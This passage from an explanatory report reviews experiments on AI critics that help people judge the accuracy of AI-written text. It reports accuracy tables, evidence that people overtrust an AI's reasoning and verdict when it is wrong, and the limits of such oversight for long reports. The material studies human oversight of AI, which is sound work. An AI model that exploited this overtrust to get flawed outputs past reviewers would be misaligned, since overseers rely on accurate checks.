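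The researchers then tried different ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. What the AI displayed made a large difference:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |

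Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Quoted evidence alone also helped when the AI was right, and it did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. With evidence for the difficult sentences, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. These results favour showing an official the passage from source 1 before the critic's verdict on "tripled".

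In a later round, the same pool of people had more practice and reached 82.7% accuracy without help. Seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the assistance as people's skills change.

Other experiments suggest that people may trust AI assistance too much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on difficult questions that the AI had answered correctly, but did not significantly improve it on those the AI had got wrong. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and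 8. The critique may have made their ratings more similar, but four ratings are too few to establish that.

These experiments don't show whether a critic helps with reports that people couldn't check alone. Saunders and colleagues' summaries took people up to about ten minutes to evaluate, CriticGPT's programs were short, and Jain and colleagues relied on careful human raters to establish which sentences were accurate. A long report with 75 sources and a disputed recommendation is much harder to check, and an experimenter may have no correct answer to the recommendation for scoring the official's judgment.
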